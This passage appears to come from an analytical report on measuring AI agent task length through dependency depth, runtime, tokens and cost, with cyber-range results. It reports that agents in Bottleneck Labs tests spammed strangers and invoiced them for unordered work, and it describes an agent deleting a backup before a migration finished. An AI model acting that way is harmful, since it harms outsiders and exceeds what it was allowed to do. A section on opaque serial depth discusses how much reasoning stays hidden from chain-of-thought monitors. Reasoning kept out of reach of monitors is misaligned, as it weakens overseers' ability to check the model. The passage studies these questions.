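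MAKER uses a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. Because no call includes the full history, the model can't get worse from having its own earlier mistakes in context, as it can in a long conversation.

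The scaffold also chooses each move by vote, asking the model repeatedly until one answer leads every other by three votes. It discards replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is the first to get *k* votes ahead is

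1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per move and no voting, the chance of getting a million moves right is practically zero. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move and raises the chance of completing the whole puzzle to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs only slightly more than ten times as much.

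The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, the model had repeated trouble with a few moves, and one took 18 rounds to settle.

The votes on a move can run in parallel, but each move has to wait for the one before it, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of moves. At one second per move, the puzzle would take 12 days, however many agents were available. A program could avoid the wait by using a known formula that gives the position of every disk after any number of moves. It could then work out all the moves in parallel, although a person with real disks would still have to make them in order.

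### Long and easy, short and hard

The million moves were easy because every prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and they tested only execution.

Voting can reduce accuracy when a step needs insight. Suppose a model finds the right idea 20% of the time and picks the same wrong idea the other 80%. If the scaffold waits until one idea leads by three votes, the chance of choosing the right one falls from 20% to about 1.5%. A system that makes a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error could therefore fail at a research project with only three steps: choosing a hypothesis, designing a test and interpreting the result. Dependency depth sets a minimum on how long a task takes, but it gives little information about how hard the steps are.

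MAKER also relied on people to define the steps. In an early experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open which important tasks can't be split into steps this simple, or can be split only with an impractical amount of computation.

They also expect safety benefits, because each call receives very little information and a small model can handle it, which should make the system easier to audit and confine. But no call checks the strategy it is given, so someone who reviewed the moves one at a time could confirm that each followed the strategy and still miss a fault in the strategy itself.

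### Looking ahead before acting

Planning depth is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead to choose its next action well. It can be small even when the chain of dependent steps is long. For example, an agent adding up a thousand receipts with a running total needs only the next receipt and the total so far at each step.

A short task can require more foresight than a long one. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent deletes a database's backup before it has finished moving the data, which leaves nothing to restore if the move goes wrong. The task has only a few steps, but the agent has to consider how later steps might fail before it carries out an earlier one.

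An agent needs to plan less if it already knows a rule for choosing its moves. In the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk goes first to the middle peg if the number of disks is even, and to the third peg if it is odd. A player who knows this rule can make the first move without looking ahead. Without it, the player may have to work through much of the puzzle to see why the choice of peg matters. MAKER's prompts included a strategy for even numbers of disks, so the model never had to look more than one move ahead. Planning depth therefore depends on what the agent knows as well as on the task, which makes it hard to assign a planning depth to the task itself.

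Researchers can more easily vary how far ahead an agent actually plans, which Otani and colleagues call its planning horizon. They compared two kinds of agent on questions about databases and Wikipedia articles. One chose one tool call at a time and read each result before choosing the next. The other wrote a complete plan first and revised it only if a call failed.

Across four models and five sets of questions, planning in full and working step by step were within four percentage points of each other in 17 of 20 comparisons. The step-by-step agents read between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many tokens, because the scaffold sent the instructions and tool descriptions again for every call. In two of the three exceptions, both with Gemini 3 Flash, the full plan was better by 15 and 17 points. When that model worked step by step, it often repeated a call that had just failed. On those two sets, it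 made at least one identical repeat call on 29% and 36% of the questions, compared with 2% and none when it planned ahead. In the third exception, the step-by-step approach was better by ten points.

Longer chains lowered accuracy under both approaches. For GPT-5-mini on one of the database sets, an increase of one standard deviation in dependency depth cut the odds of a correct answer by about 39%. A similar increase in breadth, the number of calls divided by the depth, cut them by about 37%. At a given depth, a broader graph contains more calls, so part of the effect of breadth may come from having more chances to make a mistake. Reading every result before making the next call was mostly no more helpful on deeper questions than on shallower ones.

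These questions have definite answers, and the data doesn't change while the agent works. The planning agent also had a clear signal to replan, because a failed call returned nothing valid. A wrong but plausible result would not have triggered a new plan. Otani and colleagues expect the step-by-step approach to remain better for exploratory work. METR's debugging example is a clear case, since an agent can't plan a fix for a bug it hasn't found.

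### Reasoning that stays inside the model

The calculations inside a language model also have a longest chain of dependent steps. To produce a token, a standard model passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, each of which needs the output of the layer below. The model does many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how long the chain can be. For a longer chain of reasoning, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. People can monitor this written reasoning, which is known as chain of thought.

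Brown-Cohen and colleagues define "opaque serial depth" as the longest computation a model can do without producing a readable intermediate step. It corresponds to *D* with unlimited workers, counted in simple operations such as adding two numbers. They calculate upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Complexity theorists widely believe that some planning problems can't be solved by a short chain of steps, however many calculations run in parallel. If so, a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning before it writes anything.

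*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a refined version of the measure to a wider range of models. No open model that reasons in writing exceeds a depth of 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have lengthened their models' reasoning mainly by having them write more. Teams of agents don't increase the depth as long as they communicate only in text. If a model fed its internal state back into itself for 1,000 rounds instead of writing words, its depth would be about 1,000 times as great.

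An important gap in the measure is that it counts written reasoning as readable even if training has made the text hard to follow, because Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that developers could work out before training a model. Depth alone may therefore not be enough to judge how easily a model can be monitored. For example, the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, although the company's chief scientist says the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think an increase in depth may have contributed, but regard the cause as unclear.

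A time horizon can measure how much a model manages to work out silently, within the limit set by its depth. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt applied METR's method to easy maths problems that models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. At that pace, a leading model would reach about nine minutes a year later. The human solving times were estimated by a model rather than measured.

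METR's figure for the same model was 320 minutes, about 90 times as long, on software tasks where the model could write out its reasoning and use tools. The two sets of tasks differ too much for the ratio to be exact, but most of what the model can do evidently depends on steps it writes down.

The 3.5 minutes can't be converted into a chain length. A person adds a column of numbers one at a time, but a model can add many pairs at once, so several minutes of human work might need only a short chain inside the model. The horizon could also rise without any increase in depth if models recall more or do more in parallel. These changes probably account for much of the rise, since depth has grown slowly in the open models, though the depth of Claude models isn't public.

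## Runtime, and tasks that are mostly waiting

Dependency depth limits how quickly an agent can finish a task, but it is measured in steps, and a step can take a second or a day. Wall-clock runtime is the elapsed time from the start of a run to its end. It is easy to read off a log, and developers like to quote it, but it depends on much besides the task and the agent's ability.

When a single agent does one thing at a time, its runtime is the time it spends generating text, the time its tools take, and any time spent waiting for something else. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 100 model calls and writes 60,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the writing takes 20 minutes. A two-second delay at the start of each call adds about three minutes, and 20 runs of a 30-second test suite add 10 minutes. The total is about 33 minutes.

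Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast as the regular mode. At that speed, the same run would take about 21 minutes, with every action unchanged. Hardware can make a bigger difference. In an example from *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), generating 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a data-centre chip, eight through a provider's servers, and 20 on a consumer graphics card.

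Some models also think for a long time before they answer. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task on a set of benchmarks and took more than four minutes to produce its first token. If the model was reasoning during that pause, it counts as active time, even though a user would see nothing happening.

METR doesn't report runtimes because they vary so much with the provider and the agent's setup. Human completion times don't change when a provider buys faster chips, so they make it easier to compare models released years apart. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete because they can often write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, they look fewer things up, and many of them write code faster.

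Runtime tracks the amount of work even less closely when agents run in parallel. Johnston and colleagues' study of Codex found that OpenAI's heaviest users, at the 99th percentile, accumulated 71 hours of agent runtime in a day, which requires at least three agents running at once. Parallel work also makes people's own time harder to measure. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) considered their measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who used several agents at once.

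### Runs that last for days

People who describe long runs often confuse how long the agent ran with how long a person would need to do the same work. Fortune (2026) quotes a user whose agent "has done eight hours of work while you slept", including reading a thousand pages and drafting three project plans. This could mean that the agent ran for eight hours, or that it did in a few minutes what would take a person eight hours. Fortune also reports that early users find such agents fragile and labour-intensive to manage.

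OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* presents METR's time horizon as a helpful way to think about agents that "stay coherent for longer". METR's results support OpenAI's related point that agents can complete larger pieces of work. But the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an agent's runs could get shorter even as its time horizon grows.

One of the longest runs that a developer has described took place at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In January 2026, its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that a swarm of agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026). Cursor later explained that its scaffold coordinated many thousands of agents. They made the vast majority of the changes to the browser's code, and the result was almost entirely runnable. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside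 use and expected it to have flaws.

The run shows that a scaffold can keep agents working on one large program for a week, but not that any single agent stayed on course for that long. If 1,000 agents had been busy throughout, they would have worked a total of 168,000 hours, or about 19 years. One run also can't provide a success rate, and the week excludes the time people spent making the system stable enough to run that long.

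A multi-day run by Claude had a better check on its result. Blockchain News reports that the researcher Siddharth Mishra-Sharma had the model write software that simulates light and matter in the early universe. The results came within 1% of those from CLASS, a program that cosmologists treat as a standard. Mishra-Sharma set clear success criteria at the start and let the model work across several sessions. Time can pass between sessions, so the number of days doesn't show how long the model was active.

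Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on running businesses, published less flattering results in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The agent ran a small iPhone app for 24 hours with unlimited tokens and made 1,129 tool calls. After some useful early changes to the code, it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours of wall-clock time. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Together they wrote 7.2 million tokens, or about a million each, which takes less than six hours at 50 tokens a second. None of them earned any money from customers. Even with so little active time, they sent 2,797 emails between them, and Bottleneck Labs halted two of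 the agents after discovering that they were spamming strangers and invoicing them for work nobody had ordered.

Some agents may soon run with no natural end. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarises a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex creates follow-up tasks for itself and keeps working until someone puts it to sleep. Such an agent's runtime would mainly reflect when its user decided to stop it.

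### How long people let Claude Code work

Anthropic's February 2026 study looked at ordinary use rather than showcase examples. It drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured the elapsed time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this a turn, and it can contain many model calls and tool calls. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this figure stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. People can use the tool heavily even when the typical turn is short. In a later analysis, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

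The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected sudden jumps at each model release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users also came to trust the tool more and gave it more ambitious work, while the product itself improved.

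From mid-January, the figure fell slightly, to about 42 minutes. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. The data cover only interactive sessions, so they are weak evidence about agents that run overnight on a schedule.

Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. It bases this partly on the contrast between those 42 minutes and METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because the five hours are the time a person would need. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person could finish a five-hour task in a single 42-minute turn. Anthropic's data on its own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December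 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of checking every action in advance. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

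Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Each question ends a turn, so an agent that asks sensible questions will look less autonomous by this measure than one that guesses.

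The API data show what agents do but not how long they run, because Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one run. Of the 998,481 tool calls that Claude classified, about 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw a person's involvement where there was none.

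Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. The share of runs that contain an irreversible action could be much higher. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-action runs would include at least one. The true share is probably lower because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work, but nobody can calculate it from unlinked calls. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

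### Seventy-two hours with 20 minutes of work

Suppose an agent has to start a 72-hour training run and make sure the run finishes. Starting it takes two minutes. The agent then wakes every four hours and spends a minute reading the logs. After 18 checks, it has been active for a total of 20 minutes, less than 0.5% of the runtime. The table compares this schedule with some alternatives.

| How the agent waits | Checks | Active time | Longest time before it sees a crash |
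|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every 10 minutes | 432 | 7 hours 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Checks every 4 hours | 18 | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Checks once, at the end | 1 | 3 minutes | Almost 72 hours |
| Sleeps until an alert | 1 | 3 minutes | Seconds, if the alert works |

All four agents have the same runtime and, if nothing goes wrong, the same result. Frequent checks use more active time but waste less computing time after a crash. With a check every four hours, a crash at a random moment goes unnoticed for two hours on average. An alert avoids this trade-off only for problems that somebody anticipated. For example, a crash alert won't go off if the program keeps running but the model it is training has stopped improving.

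The human completion time of this job is ambiguous too. A person would start the run, do other work, and check on it now and then. The elapsed time would be 72 hours, but the person might spend only 20 minutes on the job. A benchmark that used elapsed time would credit an agent with a three-day task even though the work was very light. This ambiguity matters more as agents take on more of these jobs. The Rundown AI reports that monitoring research runs is a growing use of agents at OpenAI.

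METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the ambiguity for people by setting its limit in active time. Participants had eight active hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The speedup in elapsed time could be smaller. If both groups also waited four hours for test runs, the totals would be 8.4 and 12 hours, a 1.4-fold speedup.

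Waiting for a person's reply is harder to plan for than waiting for a program, because the reply may come at any time or not at all. The agent has to decide when to send a reminder, whether to do other work in the meantime, and when to give up. A scaffold can avoid idle turns like the 81 in the renamed-account run by saving the agent's state, stopping calls to the model, and starting again when a message arrives or a deadline passes.

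Anthropic's API data already includes agents that run on a schedule. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy, among the highest scores, but only 1.1 for risk. Watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. These agents may run for months with nobody directing them, but most of their work is monitoring.

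### What can go wrong during the wait

An agent's information can go out of date while it waits. Suppose an agent plans to restart a server if its job fails, then goes to sleep. Meanwhile, an engineer starts using the same server. The job fails, the agent wakes up and follows its plan, and the restart destroys the engineer's work. To avoid this, the agent has to check whether anyone else is using the server just before restarting it.

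An agent can also lose its own context, especially if each waking starts a new session. In the cosmology project, Claude kept a progress file that recorded completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed. Without a record of failed approaches, later sessions waste time retrying them, according to Blockchain News. A gap in the notes can also affect other people. If an agent records that it is waiting for a supplier's answer but not that it has already sent a reminder, it may send another every time it wakes.

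An agent that checks only the current state can miss an event. A training run might crash at 1 a.m. and restart automatically from an old saved copy at 1:20. The agent checks at midnight and 4 a.m. and sees "running" both times. It would have to compare the run's progress with the time elapsed, or read the full log, to find out that hours of work had been lost.

### Models' sense of time

To plan its checks, an agent needs some idea of how long things take. Garikaparthi's experiments from April 2026 tested whether models can judge how long their own work takes. Four models estimated how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code, summarising a text or answering a question, and then did them. Most tasks took between one and 90 seconds.

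| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Garikaparthi summarises the overestimates as four- to sevenfold, but they come only from the two OpenAI models. The two small open models typically guessed too low, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. Even GPT-5's estimates tracked the actual times only moderately well.

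The models could usually tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, because the durations often differed by a factor of two or more. Garikaparthi then chose 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 got only two right, which suggests it was judging by apparent difficulty.

The models were no better at judging how long a task had taken after they finished it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for work that took eight seconds. On six longer tasks that used tools, such as debugging a project with several files, estimates made in advance were wrong by a factor of five to ten. GPT-4o also underestimated some tasks, reporting 30 seconds for ones that had run for ten minutes.

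Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from their training data how long tasks take people, but have no access to their own speed or the time that passes while they write. Lin and colleagues had the same problem with their system.

A scaffold can help an agent track time by adding a timestamp to every message and tool result. An agent that wakes after four hours can then work out how long it has waited, even if it can't predict how long its next step will take. Garikaparthi doubts that timestamps are enough and would like developers to train models on explicit timing signals. The experiments used older models and tasks of about ten minutes at most, so they don't show how well current agents cope with waits of hours or days. Until someone tests that, it is safer to base deadlines and wake-up times on logs of earlier runs than on an agent's own estimates.

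## Tokens, money and inference budgets

Tokens are an attractive measure of how much work an agent did because a faster chip shortens the agent's runtime but leaves its token count unchanged. Providers count tokens to bill for them, so almost every log contains the figure, and the unit is the same whether the agent is fixing code or booking a flight. Multiplying the count by a price gives a cost that people can compare with wages. Developers and evaluators also set inference budgets in tokens or money.

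Token counts measure a task's length only indirectly, because two agents can take exactly the same actions while one uses several times as many tokens as the other. Their costs can differ by an even larger factor.

### What goes into the count

Rereading often accounts for most of a run's tokens, because the provider counts the history as input each time the scaffold resends it. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and every call adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Over *n* calls, the model reads

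5,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. That comes to 5.45 million for 100 calls, although the full history is only about 105,000 tokens long. A run of 200 calls would need nearly four times as many. A scaffold that summarises old material would use far fewer for the same work.

Caching lowers the cost of a run without changing its token count. Providers can store the part of a prompt they have already processed and charge less when the agent sends it again. The vendor Falcon Internet lists GPT-6 Astra's prices per million tokens as $10 for fresh input, $12.50 for input written to the cache, $1 for input read from it, and $50 for output. If the model writes 600 of the 1,000 tokens that each call adds, the 100-call run costs about $58 without caching and just under $10 with it.

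Models also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one splits a file into 10,000 tokens and another into 12,500, the second model's token count is 25% higher for the same text. Some models also write more than others to do the same task. According to Falcon Internet, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra uses about 65% fewer tokens than Claude Opus 5 on equivalent agent tasks. Opus 5 would then need almost three times as many tokens for work that would take a person the same time.

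Repeated attempts also add to the total. A service that runs ten copies of an agent and returns the best answer uses about ten times the tokens. Cost reports therefore need to specify whether a figure is per attempt or per success. If an attempt costs $2 and a quarter of attempts succeed, each success costs $8 on average.

### The same bug at ten times the price

Many models let the user choose a reasoning effort, which affects how much reasoning the model writes before it acts. Suppose GPT-6 Astra fixes the same bug twice with the same 20 commands. At low effort it writes 100 tokens of reasoning before each command, and at high effort it writes 8,800. Each command is 300 tokens long and returns 700 tokens of results. The scaffold starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, caches the history, and discards the reasoning after each call.

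| | Low effort | High effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Tokens read, including rereads | 290,000 | 290,000 | 1 |
| Tokens written | 8,000 | 182,000 | 23 |
| All tokens | 298,000 | 472,000 | 1.6 |
| Cost | $0.97 | $9.67 | 10 |

The high-effort run uses 1.6 times as many tokens in total, costs 10 times as much and produces 23 times as much output. The bug would take a person the same time to fix either way. The extra reasoning might still be worth the money if it made the fix more likely to work. Real agents may also take more or fewer actions at high effort, and taking fewer would offset part of the cost.

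### A horizon measured under a limit

Evaluators cap an agent's turns, tokens, time or spending to keep tests affordable. The cap affects the result, because a run that reaches it usually counts as a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, explains that the cap used to matter little because earlier models soon lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. A larger budget mostly increased spending without improving their results.

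Larger token budgets now clearly improve performance. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, performance rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. On TerminalBench, one of the software benchmarks, scores were still rising at more than ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

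AISI also found that the compute an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, both on its own security tasks and on METR's software tasks. The pattern held when AISI looked only at the successful run that used the least compute on each task, so wasteful runs probably don't fully explain it.

Because of this relationship, a token cap can limit an agent's time horizon. If an agent needs *c* tokens for each hour the task would take a human and may use *B* tokens, it can't finish a task longer than *B*/*c* human hours, however capable it is. The Decoder reports that one simulated network attack takes a human expert about 20 hours and that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is at least 1.5 million tokens per human hour. At this rate, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would rule out any task that takes a human longer than about an hour and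 40 minutes.

According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Some tasks may need fewer tokens per hour than others, so the limit may not have stopped every longer run. METR lets its agents keep using tokens until their performance levels off, so the two organisations could report different horizons for the same model on the same tasks.

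Caps also complicate comparisons between old and new models. The Decoder describes AISI's finding that newer models gain more from a larger budget. They solve harder tasks and succeed more reliably, so a low cap understates their abilities more. But they also need fewer tokens for a given task, so they can do more work under the same cap. A trend measured at one fixed cap combines both effects.

Extra reasoning helps some tasks more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* compares agents that attack computer systems with agents that defend them, and finds that defensive investigations depend more on disciplined tool use and careful searching of system records than on the reasoning budget alone.

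In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks. This result is hard to interpret because an AI research task can be costly for different reasons. The agent may use many tokens, the experiments may need expensive chips, or skilled people might charge a lot to do the task. If the cost is mainly tokens, the result suggests that agents struggle when they have to do more processing. If it is mainly chips, they may struggle because they can afford fewer experiments. Costly tasks are also likely to be long, so separating the effects of cost and length would require comparing cheap and costly tasks that take people the same time.

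### A 32-step network at 100 million tokens

The 20-hour task, The Last Ones, is one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a series of linked stages without human help. It has 32 steps. AISI notes that its ranges at the time had no defenders who responded to the intrusion.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole network. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 (AISI's figures from April 2026). No model has finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so Mythos Preview would not have finished in any attempt under a limit of 10 million. For several older models, AISI has 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so their results at the larger budget are less certain.

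Step counts overstate partial progress. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, takes figures from AISI's paper on the range. The best Opus 4.6 run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Those steps accounted for about six of the 14 hours that the paper estimated a human expert would need, or 43%, because the later steps take longer. Another run by the same model completed only 11 steps.

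That best run took about ten hours and cost about $80 for 100 million tokens, or 80 cents per million. This low price suggests that most of the tokens were cached rereads of the agent's own history. Someone who saw only the token total could easily overestimate how much new material the agent had read or written.

### Zero Energy for $168

In November 2026, AISI tested models on a much harder simulated company network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table combines these results with the median times and costs reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

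| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median runtime | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median run on the same network cost more than three times as much. The cost of a single run is therefore a poor measure of how long a task is, even when the model stays the same.

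Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so success rates alone show no difference between them. If AISI had instead stopped each run at $200, and the agents had behaved the same way up to that point, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least six of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in at most five of 11.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures don't show that it was incapable of hacking the network. AISI ran all the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. The $168 is therefore probably less than it would cost to get through the same network with an active security team defending it.

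Thesis9 points out that AISI spent five months building the network. Some coverage contrasted this with the five-hour run, but build time doesn't measure how long a human expert would take to break in, so it can't be used to work out what GPT-6.2 Astra costs per hour of human work.

### The cost of a human hour

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success, asks whether that hourly cost is rising. He estimates that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset part of this growth. If horizons tripled every year and the cost of a task at the horizon also tripled, agents would stay equally competitive with people. If costs grew faster, METR's trend would increasingly describe tasks that agents could complete but that would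 be too expensive to run.

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. METR's total spending can't supply the first number, because METR often keeps spending long after an agent has stopped improving. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with its budget. If *h*(*C*) is the horizon reached with a budget of *C* per task, the hourly cost is

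*C*/*h*(*C*)

The cost per hour of task horizon is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where 1% more money buys a 1% longer horizon. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. Ord places the saturation point where 1% more money lengthens the horizon by only 0.1%, and acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. The models became much more expensive as they approached their limits, with Grok 4 rising to $13 an hour. The table shows Ord's figures for two OpenAI models, with the implied cost of a whole task in the last column.

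| Model | Human completion time | Cost per human hour | Implied cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

For GPT-5, a task less than three times as long costs about 24 times as much. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

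Ord had few models to work with, and the prices for OpenAI's newer ones were estimates based on o1, an expensive earlier model. The actual prices could be several times lower.

A more basic problem is that the method treats the spending limit as the amount spent. METR's curve uses results from tasks of every length, so an agent's 50% horizon rises when a higher limit lets it finish some tasks that take people four hours or more. Suppose a $20 limit raises the horizon to two hours in this way. Ord's calculation then gives $10 an hour, even if the agent's two-hour tasks cost only $1 each.

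In METR's public run records, multiplying token counts by list prices gives an estimated median cost of $1.29 for GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours. Across successive leading models, the cost of successful runs near the 50% horizon has not trended upward relative to human wages, and recent ones cost roughly 3% as much as a person. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubles about every three months.

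These estimates have the opposite weakness and may be too low. An agent may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for it, and someone who delegates work also pays for the failures. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, the agent's cost rises from 3% of the human cost to 6%. That is still far below what a human costs, so METR's records weaken Ord's case that rising expense drove the trend. They don't show whether costs stay this low on the much longer tasks of late 2026.

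The Last Ones shows how much an hourly figure can depend on how costs and hours are counted. Opus 4.6's best run cost about $13 for each of the six human hours it covered. Bowley extrapolates a cost of about $880 for a Mythos Preview run, partly because the model's tokens cost five times as much. Spread over 20 human hours, that is $44 an hour. Using the paper's earlier estimate of 14 hours, and dividing the cost of ten attempts among the three that succeeded, it is about $210 an hour. Depending on the figure used, the model is either much cheaper or considerably more expensive than Ord's $120 engineer.

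### When tokens can stand in for length

Tokens are a fair proxy for the relative length of tasks when the model, scaffold and effort setting stay the same. If an agent's successful runs typically use 2 million tokens on one task and 10 million on another, that is good evidence that the second task is longer for that agent. AISI's finding that computing needs rise with the time a task takes humans supports this use. The comparison should include several runs of each task, since costs can vary threefold between successes, and should count cached tokens the same way for both.

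The comparison is invalid if the model, scaffold or effort changes, as in the bug that cost ten times more to fix. A price cut would also make money misleading, because last year's runs would look longer than this year's. Failed runs are a poor basis for comparison even with the same agent, because a stuck agent can keep using tokens until it reaches its limit.

A high token count also does not mean that a task was difficult. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple. That is not far below the 30 million tokens that the best agents needed to get through a network that would take a human expert 20 hours.

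## The delay before consequences appear

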